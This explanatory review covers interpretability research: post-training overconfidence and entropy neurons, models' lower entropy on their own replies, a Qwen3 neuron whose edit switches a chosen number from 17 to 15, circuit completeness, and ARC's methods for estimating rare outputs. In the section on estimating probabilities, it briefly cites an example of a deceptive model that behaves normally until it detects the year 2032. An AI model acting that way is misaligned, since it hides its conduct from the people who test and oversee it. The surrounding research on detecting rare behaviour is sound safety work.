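Changes to entropy neurons could help explain why post-trained models are overconfident. If post-training weakened these neurons, the logits would shrink less and the output would become more concentrated, whether or not accuracy improved. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy over answer options for every model and benchmark tested, with no consistent gain in accuracy. One Llama model scored 82.2% on a science test both before and after tuning, but its entropy was lower afterward.

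In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether post-training had changed the neurons. In each model's last MLP layer, they took the quarter of neurons with the largest output vectors, then chose the ten whose effect on the logits was most uniform. The table shows how many of the ten each post-trained model shared with its base model.

| Base model | Compared with | Shared neurons |
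|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct version | 8 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT version | 10 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Instruct version | 9 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | SFT version | 8 of 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | Instruct version | 9 of 10 |

Each of these layers has more than 10,000 neurons, so the overlap can't be due to chance. For the shared neurons, a measure that combines the size of the output vector with how uniform its effect is differed by less than 2% on average. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence.

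The data support only the conclusion that post-training neither created a new set of entropy neurons nor rewrote the output vectors of the old ones. Du and colleagues compared weights and didn't measure activations or disable any neurons. In the example with logits 4 apart, a neuron's activation might drop from high in the base model to zero in the tuned one because earlier layers now send it different inputs. The odds would rise from 11:1 to 55:1, but the neuron would still look unchanged in a comparison of weights. In Baroni and colleagues' models, the neurons did lose all their effect while their weights looked the same, and even the control's ordinary fine-tuning weakened them.

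The selection could also have missed some neurons. Tighidet and colleagues found that the entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B have smaller output vectors than other neurons, so a filter for large vectors might exclude their counterparts in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. A direct test would be to run the base and tuned models on identical text, copy the base model's activations for these neurons into the tuned model, and measure how much of the lost entropy returns.

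### Lower entropy on a model's own text

The concentration of a post-trained model's output also depends on the text it is processing. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, report that the next-token entropy of post-trained models is three to four times lower for on-policy text than for other text. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages without a chat template.

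That contrast combines several differences, since web pages vary more than a chatbot's explanations and also lack the chat format. To separate these, G. and Lindsey had five instruction-tuned models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. They then ran each model over all the replies and computed its output distribution after every token. Each model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. Some replies being easier to predict can't alone explain this result, because all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on the same model's replies.

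The prompt format also affected Llama's entropy, which was lowest when a reply appeared as the assistant's turn. Llama's own replies still gave lower entropy than other models' replies when both appeared as the user's turn or as plain text. On the same texts, the base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy for the tuned version's replies as for other models' replies, and the format mattered much less.

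When all five models were instructed to write as a pirate or as a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. With Llama alone, G. and Lindsey varied the character that wrote a reply and the character named in the prompt when the model read the reply back. Entropy was lower when the two characters matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant.

G. and Lindsey describe the result as implicit recognition of a model's own text, but the network could produce it without identifying the author. A model's own replies contain the phrases to which it assigns the highest probability, and its next-token distribution may be most concentrated after those phrases.

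### Effects of model size and training stage

The difference between a model's own text and other models' text grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Each size group contained only two or three models, some from different developers, so size wasn't the only thing that varied. Even the largest of these differences is much smaller than the difference between chat replies and web pages, which suggests that the latter comes mostly from the kind of text and its format.

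Checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B show that the effect appears during post-training. The base model had about the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. After SFT, entropy was lower on its own text in the assistant's turn but higher in the other two formats. After DPO, it was lower on its own text in all three formats, and RLVR widened the gap, mostly outside the assistant's turn.

SFT and DPO usually train on replies written by other models or people, so a model can come to respond differently to its own output without being trained on it. G. and Lindsey suggest that one possible reason is a feedback loop in which training on assistant replies makes the model more confident when it writes one, so it produces fewer surprising tokens, and a run of unsurprising tokens lowers the entropy further. The timing across training stages also resembles that of the diversity loss in the smaller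 Olmo 3 reasoning models, where most of the loss came at SFT. But G. and Lindsey compared training stages in only one line of models, and low next-token entropy on an existing text is a different measure from variety across replies.

### Settling on a topic before the first word

Replies can cover many topics even when each reply has low entropy, so G. and Lindsey measured topic variety separately. They sampled 50 replies to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", at a temperature of 1. For every request, replies from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B covered fewer topics than those from its base version, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the replies.

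They argue that the tuned model has already settled on a topic before it writes its first token. If all 50 replies named the same food, that would be true in one sense, because the prompt and the weights would determine the topic whatever the sampler picked. But the network might not yet represent the food internally, and might work it out only when it reached the word.

To look for such a representation, the researchers began the model's reply with "Haggis is", once after a request to describe haggis and once after the open request for any food. They measured the average entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens. In all eight subject areas, the tuned model had higher entropy after the open request, as one would expect if the supplied words conflicted with a topic it had already chosen. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the supplied words narrowed a choice of topics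 that was still wide.

Another test used keys and values, the stored results from earlier tokens that attention heads read. G. and Lindsey asked the tuned model to answer a request and then judge whether someone else had written the start of its reply. After the model had answered an open request freely, they replaced the stored results for that request with those from a specific one, such as the request about haggis. In all eight areas, this could make the model wrongly report that someone else had written its opening. The reverse also worked. In five areas where the model had correctly detected an inserted opening, with probabilities of 0.56 to 0.99, inserting the stored results from the matching specific request lowered the probability to 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the others.

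This shows that the judgment depends on comparing the reply with information stored at the request. It is weaker evidence that the model had stored a chosen topic at the open request, because the replacement came from a prompt that named haggis. A model that only checks whether a reply fits its question would give the same results. A stronger test would read the intended food from the activations at the open request, then show that changing it there changes the food in the reply.

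### An internal measure of surprise

G. and Lindsey attribute part of the effect of a model's own text to how surprising the text is. A token's surprise is $S = -\log p$, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. If low surprise leads to low entropy, then sampling at a low temperature, which favors likely tokens, should steadily lower a model's entropy as it writes. This happened even in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, whose entropy fell over the course of a text at low temperatures, stayed roughly level at a temperature of 1 and rose at a high one.

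They then fixed a text, added one token and measured the entropy *H* before and after. Varying the added token from the most likely to quite unlikely ones gave an approximately linear relation:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The term *S* − *H* is the token's surprise minus the entropy, which is the average surprise under the model's own predictions. The sensitivity *a* was similar for the base model on web text and for the tuned model on web text and in a chat. The constant β was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chat, where entropy fell even after a token whose surprise equaled the entropy.

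The first term can explain why other models' text raises a model's entropy. For example, if *a* is 0.2, β is zero, the entropy is 1 nat and the other model's text has an average surprise of 1.5 nats, each token raises the entropy by about 10%. When a model samples its own text at a temperature of 1, the average surprise equals the entropy, so the first term averages to zero. The drop in entropy during a chat therefore has to come from β, for which there is no mechanism yet.

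The value of β may also depend on where in the text the researchers measured it. In the chats, they added the token at the start of the reply, where one word can determine the whole opening sentence. If every later token reduced the entropy by the same proportion, it would soon be close to zero, so the relation can't hold unchanged through a long reply. They also didn't fit the relation to the base model in a chat format.

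To test whether the network uses an internal measure of surprise, G. and Lindsey grouped the activations by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each group. They subtracted the overall average from a group's average and added half the difference to the activations in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers. Steering toward the low-surprise groups lowered the output entropy, and steering toward the high-surprise groups raised it. The change in entropy was roughly as large as the surprise value they steered toward. This worked with averages from the tuned model's own text and with those from the base model, although each condition had only ten texts.

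### Information that doesn't control the output

The same method gave a very different result for entropy. Activations in the tuned model contain clear information about how uncertain the next prediction will be, and G. and Lindsey could sort them by entropy as neatly as by surprise. But when they steered toward groups with entropies from 0 to 0.93 nats, the output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. The slope of output entropy against target entropy was 0.011 in chats and 0.035 on web text, but it would have been close to 1 if this representation controlled the output.

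According to G. and Lindsey, many representations that are easy to read have little causal effect, so changing them does little to change the output, although the detailed figures cover only this one. Predicting a model's entropy from its activations therefore isn't enough to show what sets the entropy.

The two interventions weren't perfectly matched, because the entropy test used a larger push than the surprise test but applied it to 17 layers instead of 40. The entropy test is still a useful control, since it shows that pushing the activations hard along a related direction isn't enough to change the output entropy.

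The direction of these representations also depends on the text. At one middle layer, the tuned model's representations on web text mostly pointed the same way as the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for all but one of the quantities measured. On the tuned model's own replies, the similarities were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. A tool built to read uncertainty from a base model's activations may therefore fail on a chatbot's own replies.

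Other internal signs of entropy are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) measures curvature, or how sharply the internal activations change direction from token to token. In checkpoints from a pretraining run, curvature began to predict next-token entropy after about 0.7% of training, and the association then grew stronger. It therefore exists long before post-training, but its growth across checkpoints doesn't show whether curvature affects entropy or the reverse.

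*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) computes an entropy at every layer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, while in a version trained with reinforcement learning it stayed above 5 nats until a point between layers 15 and 20. So entropy doesn't necessarily fall at an earlier layer in a post-trained model, even if the model's final distribution is more concentrated.

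### How much of the concentration these mechanisms cover

Entropy neurons could account for at most part of what post-training does. Kadavath and colleagues corrected the calibration of RLHF models with a single temperature of 2.5, and entropy neurons could produce that kind of overconfidence if they shrank the logits less after post-training. Nobody has compared these neurons' activations before and after post-training, so whether this happens is unknown. Their influence on ordinary text also seems modest. Disabling the top three lowered GPT-2 Medium's entropy by about 3%, although the 70% drop on repeated text shows that a single neuron can matter much more in some contexts.

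However, scaling all the logits by the same factor doesn't change their order, so it can't explain reversals such as the one Ansari measured in Qwen3-1.7B, whose most likely number changed from 17 to 15. That change may instead come from the difference in prompt format.

The effects that G. and Lindsey found don't explain such a case either. Ansari's tuned models gave their number right after an opening that Ansari had supplied, so no earlier text of their own could have lowered their entropy. Sensitivity to surprise was about the same in the base and tuned models, so it isn't what post-training changed. Early commitment to a topic is itself a form of concentration, and it still needs to be explained. These mechanisms may matter more in long replies, where small reductions in entropy at each token can add up, but G. and Lindsey ran many of their experiments on one 70-billion-parameter model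 from 2024, with simple questions.

The share of the post-training change that acts through any of these components is therefore unmeasured, and it is probably small for one-word answers. Explaining why a model gives one particular answer also requires components that raise some tokens' logits above others, such as the neurons that researchers have edited to change which number a model chooses.

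## Tracing a single choice through the network

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu looked for neurons that influence which number Qwen3-4B chooses. (The model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35.) They found a single neuron that, when edited, can push the model toward 17 or away from it, and they traced the effect of one such edit through the later layers. Their experiments partly explain how an edit changes the answer, but they explain much less about why the unedited model favours 17.

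### Finding a neuron to edit

The number a model picks most often depends on the range it is given, so Huang and Liu looked for neurons whose activation changes with the range. They compared each of twelve wordings of a request for a number from 1 to 30 with the same wording for a range ending at 20, 35, 40 or 50. For each neuron in the last quarter of the layers, they measured how much its activation differed between the two prompts just before the model wrote its number.

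They used this difference to score each neuron in two ways. The first score multiplied it by the neuron's direct effect on the first-digit logits. The second multiplied it by a gradient, which estimates how a small change in the activation would alter the odds between 17 and the other prompt's answer, including effects through later layers. They selected twenty candidates from the top-scoring neurons on both lists and set each candidate's activation to zero in turn. They discarded those whose removal changed the model's usual answer for 1 to 10, 1 to 30 or 1 to 100, then chose the neuron whose removal most increased the probability of 17 in the range 1 to 40.

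The winning neuron, 8172 in layer 29, ranked first by gradient but only 31st by direct push. A later measurement suggests that the ranks differed because most of the neuron's effect was indirect. In two prompts for the range 1 to 40, zeroing the neuron changed the answer from 23 to 17. The loss of its direct push accounted for about 7% of the change in the score for "2" relative to "1", while changes in the MLPs of the last four layers accounted for about 87%.

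Huang and Liu tested the neuron on new wordings of the request for a number from 1 to 40, sampling 32 replies to each at a temperature of 0.7. They repeated the test on two related models, using a different neuron in Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Wordings | Share of 17, unedited | Share of 17, neuron zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

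Zeroing any of 100 random neurons with output vectors of the same length raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003. This control is limited because a neuron's contribution also depends on its activation, and some of the random neurons may have been nearly inactive. The search found no single neuron that met the criterion in Qwen3-14B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

The number 17 became more common without this neuron, so the neuron does not promote 17. In the range 1 to 40, it seems to raise the probability of numbers that begin with 2 or 3, and without it the rest of the network makes 17 more likely. The effect depends on the range. In the 2507 model, zeroing the neuron raised the probability of 17 by 0.28 for 1 to 35, by 0.03 for 1 to 38 and not at all for 1 to 45.

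The neuron can also affect answers to questions that aren't free choices. Zeroing it in Qwen3-4B usually made little difference on 571 arithmetic problems, but it changed the probability of the correct answer by more than 0.05 in 3.4% of them, and by 0.62 at most.

It also does not set how concentrated the choice is. Zeroing it barely changed the average KL divergence from an even distribution, which went from 2.31 to 2.30 nats across requests with several ranges and phrasings. The divergence for individual prompts changed by 0.18 nats on average, rising for some and falling for others.

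### A different second digit after the same first digit

Qwen models write 17 one digit at a time, so an edit can change the probability of either digit or of stopping after them. Huang and Liu found an edit that changed the second digit but not the first.

They added 1.82 to the neuron's activation at the last position before the number, raising it from −9.86 to −8.04, and removed the edit before the model processed its next token. For a prompt that asked for one integer in the "inclusive interval" from 1 to 30, the greedy answer changed from 17 to 15. The model wrote "1" first in both runs, so it had read the same text in each when it chose the second digit. The edit was no longer active at that point.

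| Run | Probability of 17 | Probability of 15 | Probability of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.596 | 0.404 | 0.00000018 |
| Edited | 0.492 | 0.507 | 0.00000010 |

The edit changed the answer because the two numbers were already close in probability. Huang and Liu had tried the same edit on 18 prompts and chose this one because it was the only one whose top answer changed. The edit shifted the odds from 17 toward 15 in all 18, by 0.28 nats on average. But in the median prompt, one of the two numbers was hundreds of millions of times as likely as the other, so a shift of that size made no visible difference.

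### Stored attention state

The edit could have affected the second digit only through the stored keys and values that attention heads read from earlier positions. It took place in layer 29's MLP, after that layer's attention, so it could change only the keys and values stored by layers 30 to 35 at the edited position. Huang and Liu swapped these keys and values between the runs and measured the log-odds of "7" over "5" after the shared "1". Without a swap, the log-odds were +0.39 in the unedited run and −0.03 in the edited one.

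Swapping all six layers reproduced the other run exactly, as the architecture guarantees. When layers were swapped two at a time, layers 32 and 33 accounted for about 68% of the difference in either direction. Swapping only their values accounted for 54%, and swapping only their keys for 14%.

Swapping the unedited results from these two layers into the edited run changed its answer back to 17, but swapping the edited results into the unedited run didn't change its answer to 15. Each swap moved the log-odds by about 0.29. The outcomes differed because the edited run was only 0.03 from a tie, while the unedited run was 0.39 from one. Counting only changed answers would wrongly suggest that these layers matter more in one direction than in the other.

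Huang and Liu then looked for the attention heads that read the altered values. They built a hybrid run by putting the unedited values back into layers 32 and 33 of the edited run. Copying the output of head 26 in layer 33 from the hybrid run into the edited run raised the log-odds from −0.03 to +0.12 and restored 17. This increase was 82% of the effect of copying all 32 heads in the layer, but only 36% of the effect of the original edit.

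Copying the other 31 heads without head 26 also restored 17, but raised the log-odds only to 0.004. When two answers are nearly tied, many components can flip the choice, so a flip is poor evidence that a particular component is the main route.

### Later layers change the effect

Head 26 directly contributed 0.022 nats to the log-odds and the other 31 heads contributed 0.023, but their final effects were 0.153 and 0.034. The difference had to arise after layer 33. Huang and Liu suspected the MLPs in the last two layers, which respond to whatever attention adds to the residual stream, so they repeated the replacements with those MLPs' outputs fixed at their values from the edited run.

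| MLP outputs held fixed | Effect of head 26 | Effect of the other 31 heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.034 |
| Layer 34 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| Layer 35 | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| Both | 0.033 | 0.031 |

With both MLPs held fixed, the gap between the two effects fell from 0.119 to 0.0025 nats, so these MLPs produced nearly all of it. Huang and Liu calculated the single-layer rows from saved activations, without generating new answers. Layer 34's MLP strengthened the effect of head 26 but weakened the other heads' effect. In a second prompt, it strengthened the other heads' effect when layer 35 could change and weakened it when layer 35 was held fixed. A diagram that labelled this MLP as either supporting or opposing 7 would be wrong in one of these cases.

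Later layers can also cancel most of an edit's effect, or even reverse it. For the range 21 to 40, the neuron's full effect on the first-digit probabilities was only about a third the size of its direct effect. Zeroing the neuron favoured 15 over 17 in all twelve wordings for the range 1 to 30, but 17 over 15 in all twelve for the range 1 to 40. The starting activations and the text before the answer also differed, so the range alone may not explain the reversal.

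*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) found opposing effects in late layers on another task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to answer 2,500 questions in one word without using the expected word. When the model would otherwise have given that word with at least 0.8 probability, it still used the word in 44% of samples. On these prompts, the last layer's MLP raised the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 when the model failed and 9.7 when it succeeded, while attention lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2, respectively.

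Rana also found that the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this attention pattern does not explain the failures.

### A good estimate that misses the switch

The pathway experiments concern the odds between two numbers. To see whether they could predict the whole distribution over 30 numbers, Huang and Liu returned to the 18 prompts. For each prompt, they estimated the edited distribution from the other 17:

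$$\hat q(n) \propto q_0(n)\,e^{m(n)}$$

Here $q_0(n)$ is the probability of the number $n$ before the edit, and $m(n)$ is the median change in its log-probability across the other prompts. The error is the KL divergence between the actual edited distribution and the estimate. The estimate's total error over the prompts was 89.0% lower than the error from assuming that the edit changes nothing.

For the prompt whose answer switched, it removed 88.9% but still predicted 17. The log-odds of 17 over 15 started at +0.39. The estimate from the other prompts was a fall of 0.28, which would leave 17 ahead by 0.11. The actual fall was 0.42, which put 15 ahead by 0.03. Switching the order of two nearly equal answers barely changes the KL divergence, but it changes which one greedy decoding picks.

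The estimate picked the right top answer for the other 17 prompts, but assuming that nothing changes would have done the same. The pooled 89% mostly reflects two prompts, which account for 86% of the total movement, and Huang and Liu devised the estimate after they had all 18 results. The estimate also describes a pattern in the outputs without identifying what produces it. A control neuron had a similarly consistent effect on the numbers from 10 to 19, in roughly the opposite direction.

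The same data show that the neuron does more than move probability between first digits. The edit also changed the odds among numbers with the same first digit, so even a perfect forecast of the first-digit shares could have removed at most 40.9% of the error.

Predictions about one pair of numbers can be correct without explaining the model's answer. Huang and Liu predicted that raising the neuron's activation would favour 17 over 23 and that lowering it would do the opposite. This held in 34 of 36 tests, and in the other two the effect was too small to count. It also held for the switching prompt, where the log-odds of 17 over 23 rose by 0.40. But 17 lost probability there because 15 gained, and the log-odds rose only because 23, which was never a likely answer, fell proportionally more. A distribution over 30 numbers has 29 independent log-odds, and the work on stored state and later layers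 explains part of the change in one of them.

### Prompts where the switch did not recur

Huang and Liu tested the same neuron and attention head on a new wording, "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive", and made the edit 5% larger. The log-odds of "7" over "5" after the first digit fell from 10.93 to 10.57. The head's effect was still in the expected direction and made up about 28% of the edit's total effect, but every answer stayed at 17.

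They then wrote twelve more versions of the prompt and set the criteria before running any of them. A prompt qualified only if the unedited model answered 17 and both runs began with "1". Only one qualified. Of the others, five produced 15, one each produced 23, 25 and 5, and in three the model hadn't settled on a number after 80 tokens. In the qualifying prompt, the edit lowered the log-odds from 5.85 to 5.44 and the answer stayed at 17. As before, holding the last two MLPs fixed removed most of the gap between head 26 and the other heads, reducing it from 0.147 to 0.010 nats.

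Huang and Liu made no edits on the other eleven wordings, so those wordings aren't evidence against the pathway. The entry rule was stricter than necessary, because the five prompts that produced 15 would have suited a test of "7" against "5" just as well. So far, the edit has changed the answer through this pathway on one prompt. On two others, parts of the pathway had the expected effect, but the answer didn't change.

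### Control over an answer and its normal cause

An edit forces an activation to a value that the model might not reach by itself in that context. To learn whether the neuron helps to produce the model's ordinary choices, Huang and Liu gave it values that do occur. They took its activation from a prompt that asked for an equal chance for every number and inserted it into a run on an ordinary request, and the reverse. If the neuron carried the difference between the two instructions, the output should have moved toward that of the other prompt. They measured this movement as

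$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum \mathrm{JS}(\text{patched}, \text{donor})}{\sum \mathrm{JS}(\text{original}, \text{donor})}$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the donor is the prompt that supplied the activation, and the sums run over all pairs of prompts. A value of 1 means that the output matches the donor's, and 0 means no progress. The two instructions gave very different distributions, with a total variation distance of about 0.65 to 0.71. Swapping the neuron's activation produced progress of only 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001 in the three models.

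A related test swapped activations between ordinary requests and requests for a random number. Swapping only this neuron's activation moved the output slightly in the wrong direction (−0.06 in Qwen3-4B and −0.04 in Qwen3-8B). Swapping the whole residual stream at the same layer and position gave 0.42 and 0.35, so much of the information about the instruction was present there, but this neuron carried little of it.

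The effect of an earlier answer in the conversation followed the same pattern. Swapping the neuron's activation between prompts with different earlier numbers gave progress of about 0.001, while swapping the stored keys and values for the earlier number gave 0.75 in Qwen3-4B and 0.90 in Qwen3-8B, measured on the rest of the new number once its first digit was fixed.

Some individual swaps had large effects that don't show in these averages. Between 7% and 13% of the instruction swaps moved more than a tenth of the probability, some toward the donor and some away from it. *F* also understates movement that leaves the top answer unchanged. In Huang and Liu's example, an edit that moves the log-odds from −16 to −4, half the distance to +8, scores only 0.065. But the comparison with the whole residual stream used the same measure and prompts, so this weakness alone can't explain why the neuron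 did so much worse.

Huang and Liu do not establish where the preference for 17 comes from or which earlier components set the neuron's activation. They ran every experiment on post-trained models, so the study doesn't show whether the neuron's role arose during post-training or was already present after pretraining. To find out, researchers would need to make the same edits in matching base and post-trained checkpoints, then search for the training examples that changed the relevant weights.

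The preference for 17 also shifts with details that look irrelevant. Across six questions, adding an empty reasoning block to the prompt raised the average share of 17 from 0.28 to 0.85, even though the wording of each question and the opening of the reply stayed the same.

### Judging how complete an explanation is

Researchers call the set of components behind a behaviour a circuit, and they judge a proposed circuit by three properties. It is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled or replaced with averages. It is complete if removing any part has the same effect on the circuit as on the whole network, which isn't the case when a component outside the circuit can take over. It is minimal if every part is needed. Huang and Liu don't establish any of these properties for number choice. A circuit built around one head could easily be incomplete, since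 31 heads could restore 17 without head 26.

These percentages also can't be combined into a completeness score. The 68% for two layers of stored state, the 82% for head 26 within its layer and the 36% for the same head within the whole edit are shares of different totals, so multiplying them is meaningless. All three describe an imposed change rather than a share of the model's natural preference for 17.

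Another test replaces part of the network, often the MLPs, with a simpler model whose components people can interpret. The KL divergence between the original output distribution and the new one measures the error this introduces. Suppose the original network assigns probability 0.60 to the answer 17 and 0.40 to 15, while the simplified version assigns them 0.48 and 0.52. The divergence is only 0.03 nats, but the most likely answer changes from 17 to 15. Small divergences also add up over a reply, because the divergence between two distributions over complete replies is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, the total for a 200-token reply is 10 nats.

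Attribution graphs use such a replacement to explain the model's output on a single prompt. They show how much each interpretable feature contributed to later features and to the logit of the chosen token. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original MLPs exactly, so the graph includes the difference as unexplained error terms. These terms make the graph match the original output by construction, so the size of the error terms is a better guide than the match to how complete the explanation is.

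The usual method also holds attention patterns at their values from the original run, so the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. In Huang and Liu's case, part of the edit's effect passed through stored keys, which help determine where heads attend. A graph with fixed attention would leave out any contribution from a changed pattern. Researchers usually also remove weak connections to keep the graph readable, but when two numbers are nearly tied, many weak connections together could determine the answer.

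Labelling individual neurons, a separate problem, has recently begun to look easier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* reports an estimate by the company Goodfire, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. These labels could make a circuit much easier to read. But they don't measure how much of an output distribution the circuit accounts for, and a neuron with one clear function can still have opposite effects on 17 and 15 in different ranges.

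### Estimating probabilities without sampling

An explanation passes a stricter test if someone can use it to calculate how often a network will produce an output. Researchers usually have to estimate this by sampling when the question covers long replies or a large range of prompts, but an event whose probability is far below 1/*N* will probably never appear in *N* samples. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

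The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization, is trying to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights. Its post *Competing with sampling* contrasts this aim with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research seeks. ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use to estimate a network's average output, whether or not a person can follow them. ARC wants these estimates to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

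For a single neuron, we can calculate the average output instead of estimating it from samples. Suppose the neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and the input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

In a network, the neurons' inputs are correlated, and after the first layer they no longer follow a normal distribution exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this with cumulant propagation. The method starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and adds higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution. It then calculates how each layer changes these numbers, through to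 the output. If the method tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network *n* neurons wide, its squared error is roughly proportional to $1/n^K$.

Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of the method needs about *n* times less computation than sampling when the depth is fixed and the target error is small enough. The proof covers networks with random weights and polynomial activation functions. They also tested networks up to 256 neurons wide with the ordinary activation function described above. The method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, it became worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimized the code.

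The advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

None of these networks had attention layers or processed text, and apart from a small training demonstration, none had been trained. ARC explains in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that training is an obstacle because the method assumes that activations stay close to a normal distribution and that the simplest departures from it matter most. Training can make particular, more complicated departures important, so the algorithm would need a guide to which ones to track. ARC hopes to update such a guide after each training step but doesn't yet have a method for doing so. Hilton's team has separately tested ways to estimate rare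 outputs in small language models with one to four layers.

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledges that good estimates are hard to design even for tiny trained networks, and that its methods for random networks break down as depth grows. The contest offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, but only for random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the second, which closed to submissions on October 17, 2026, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep.

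These methods are still far from working on language models. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, notes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a set of random maths problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks explanations that would allow such predictions very probably exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the model was. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.
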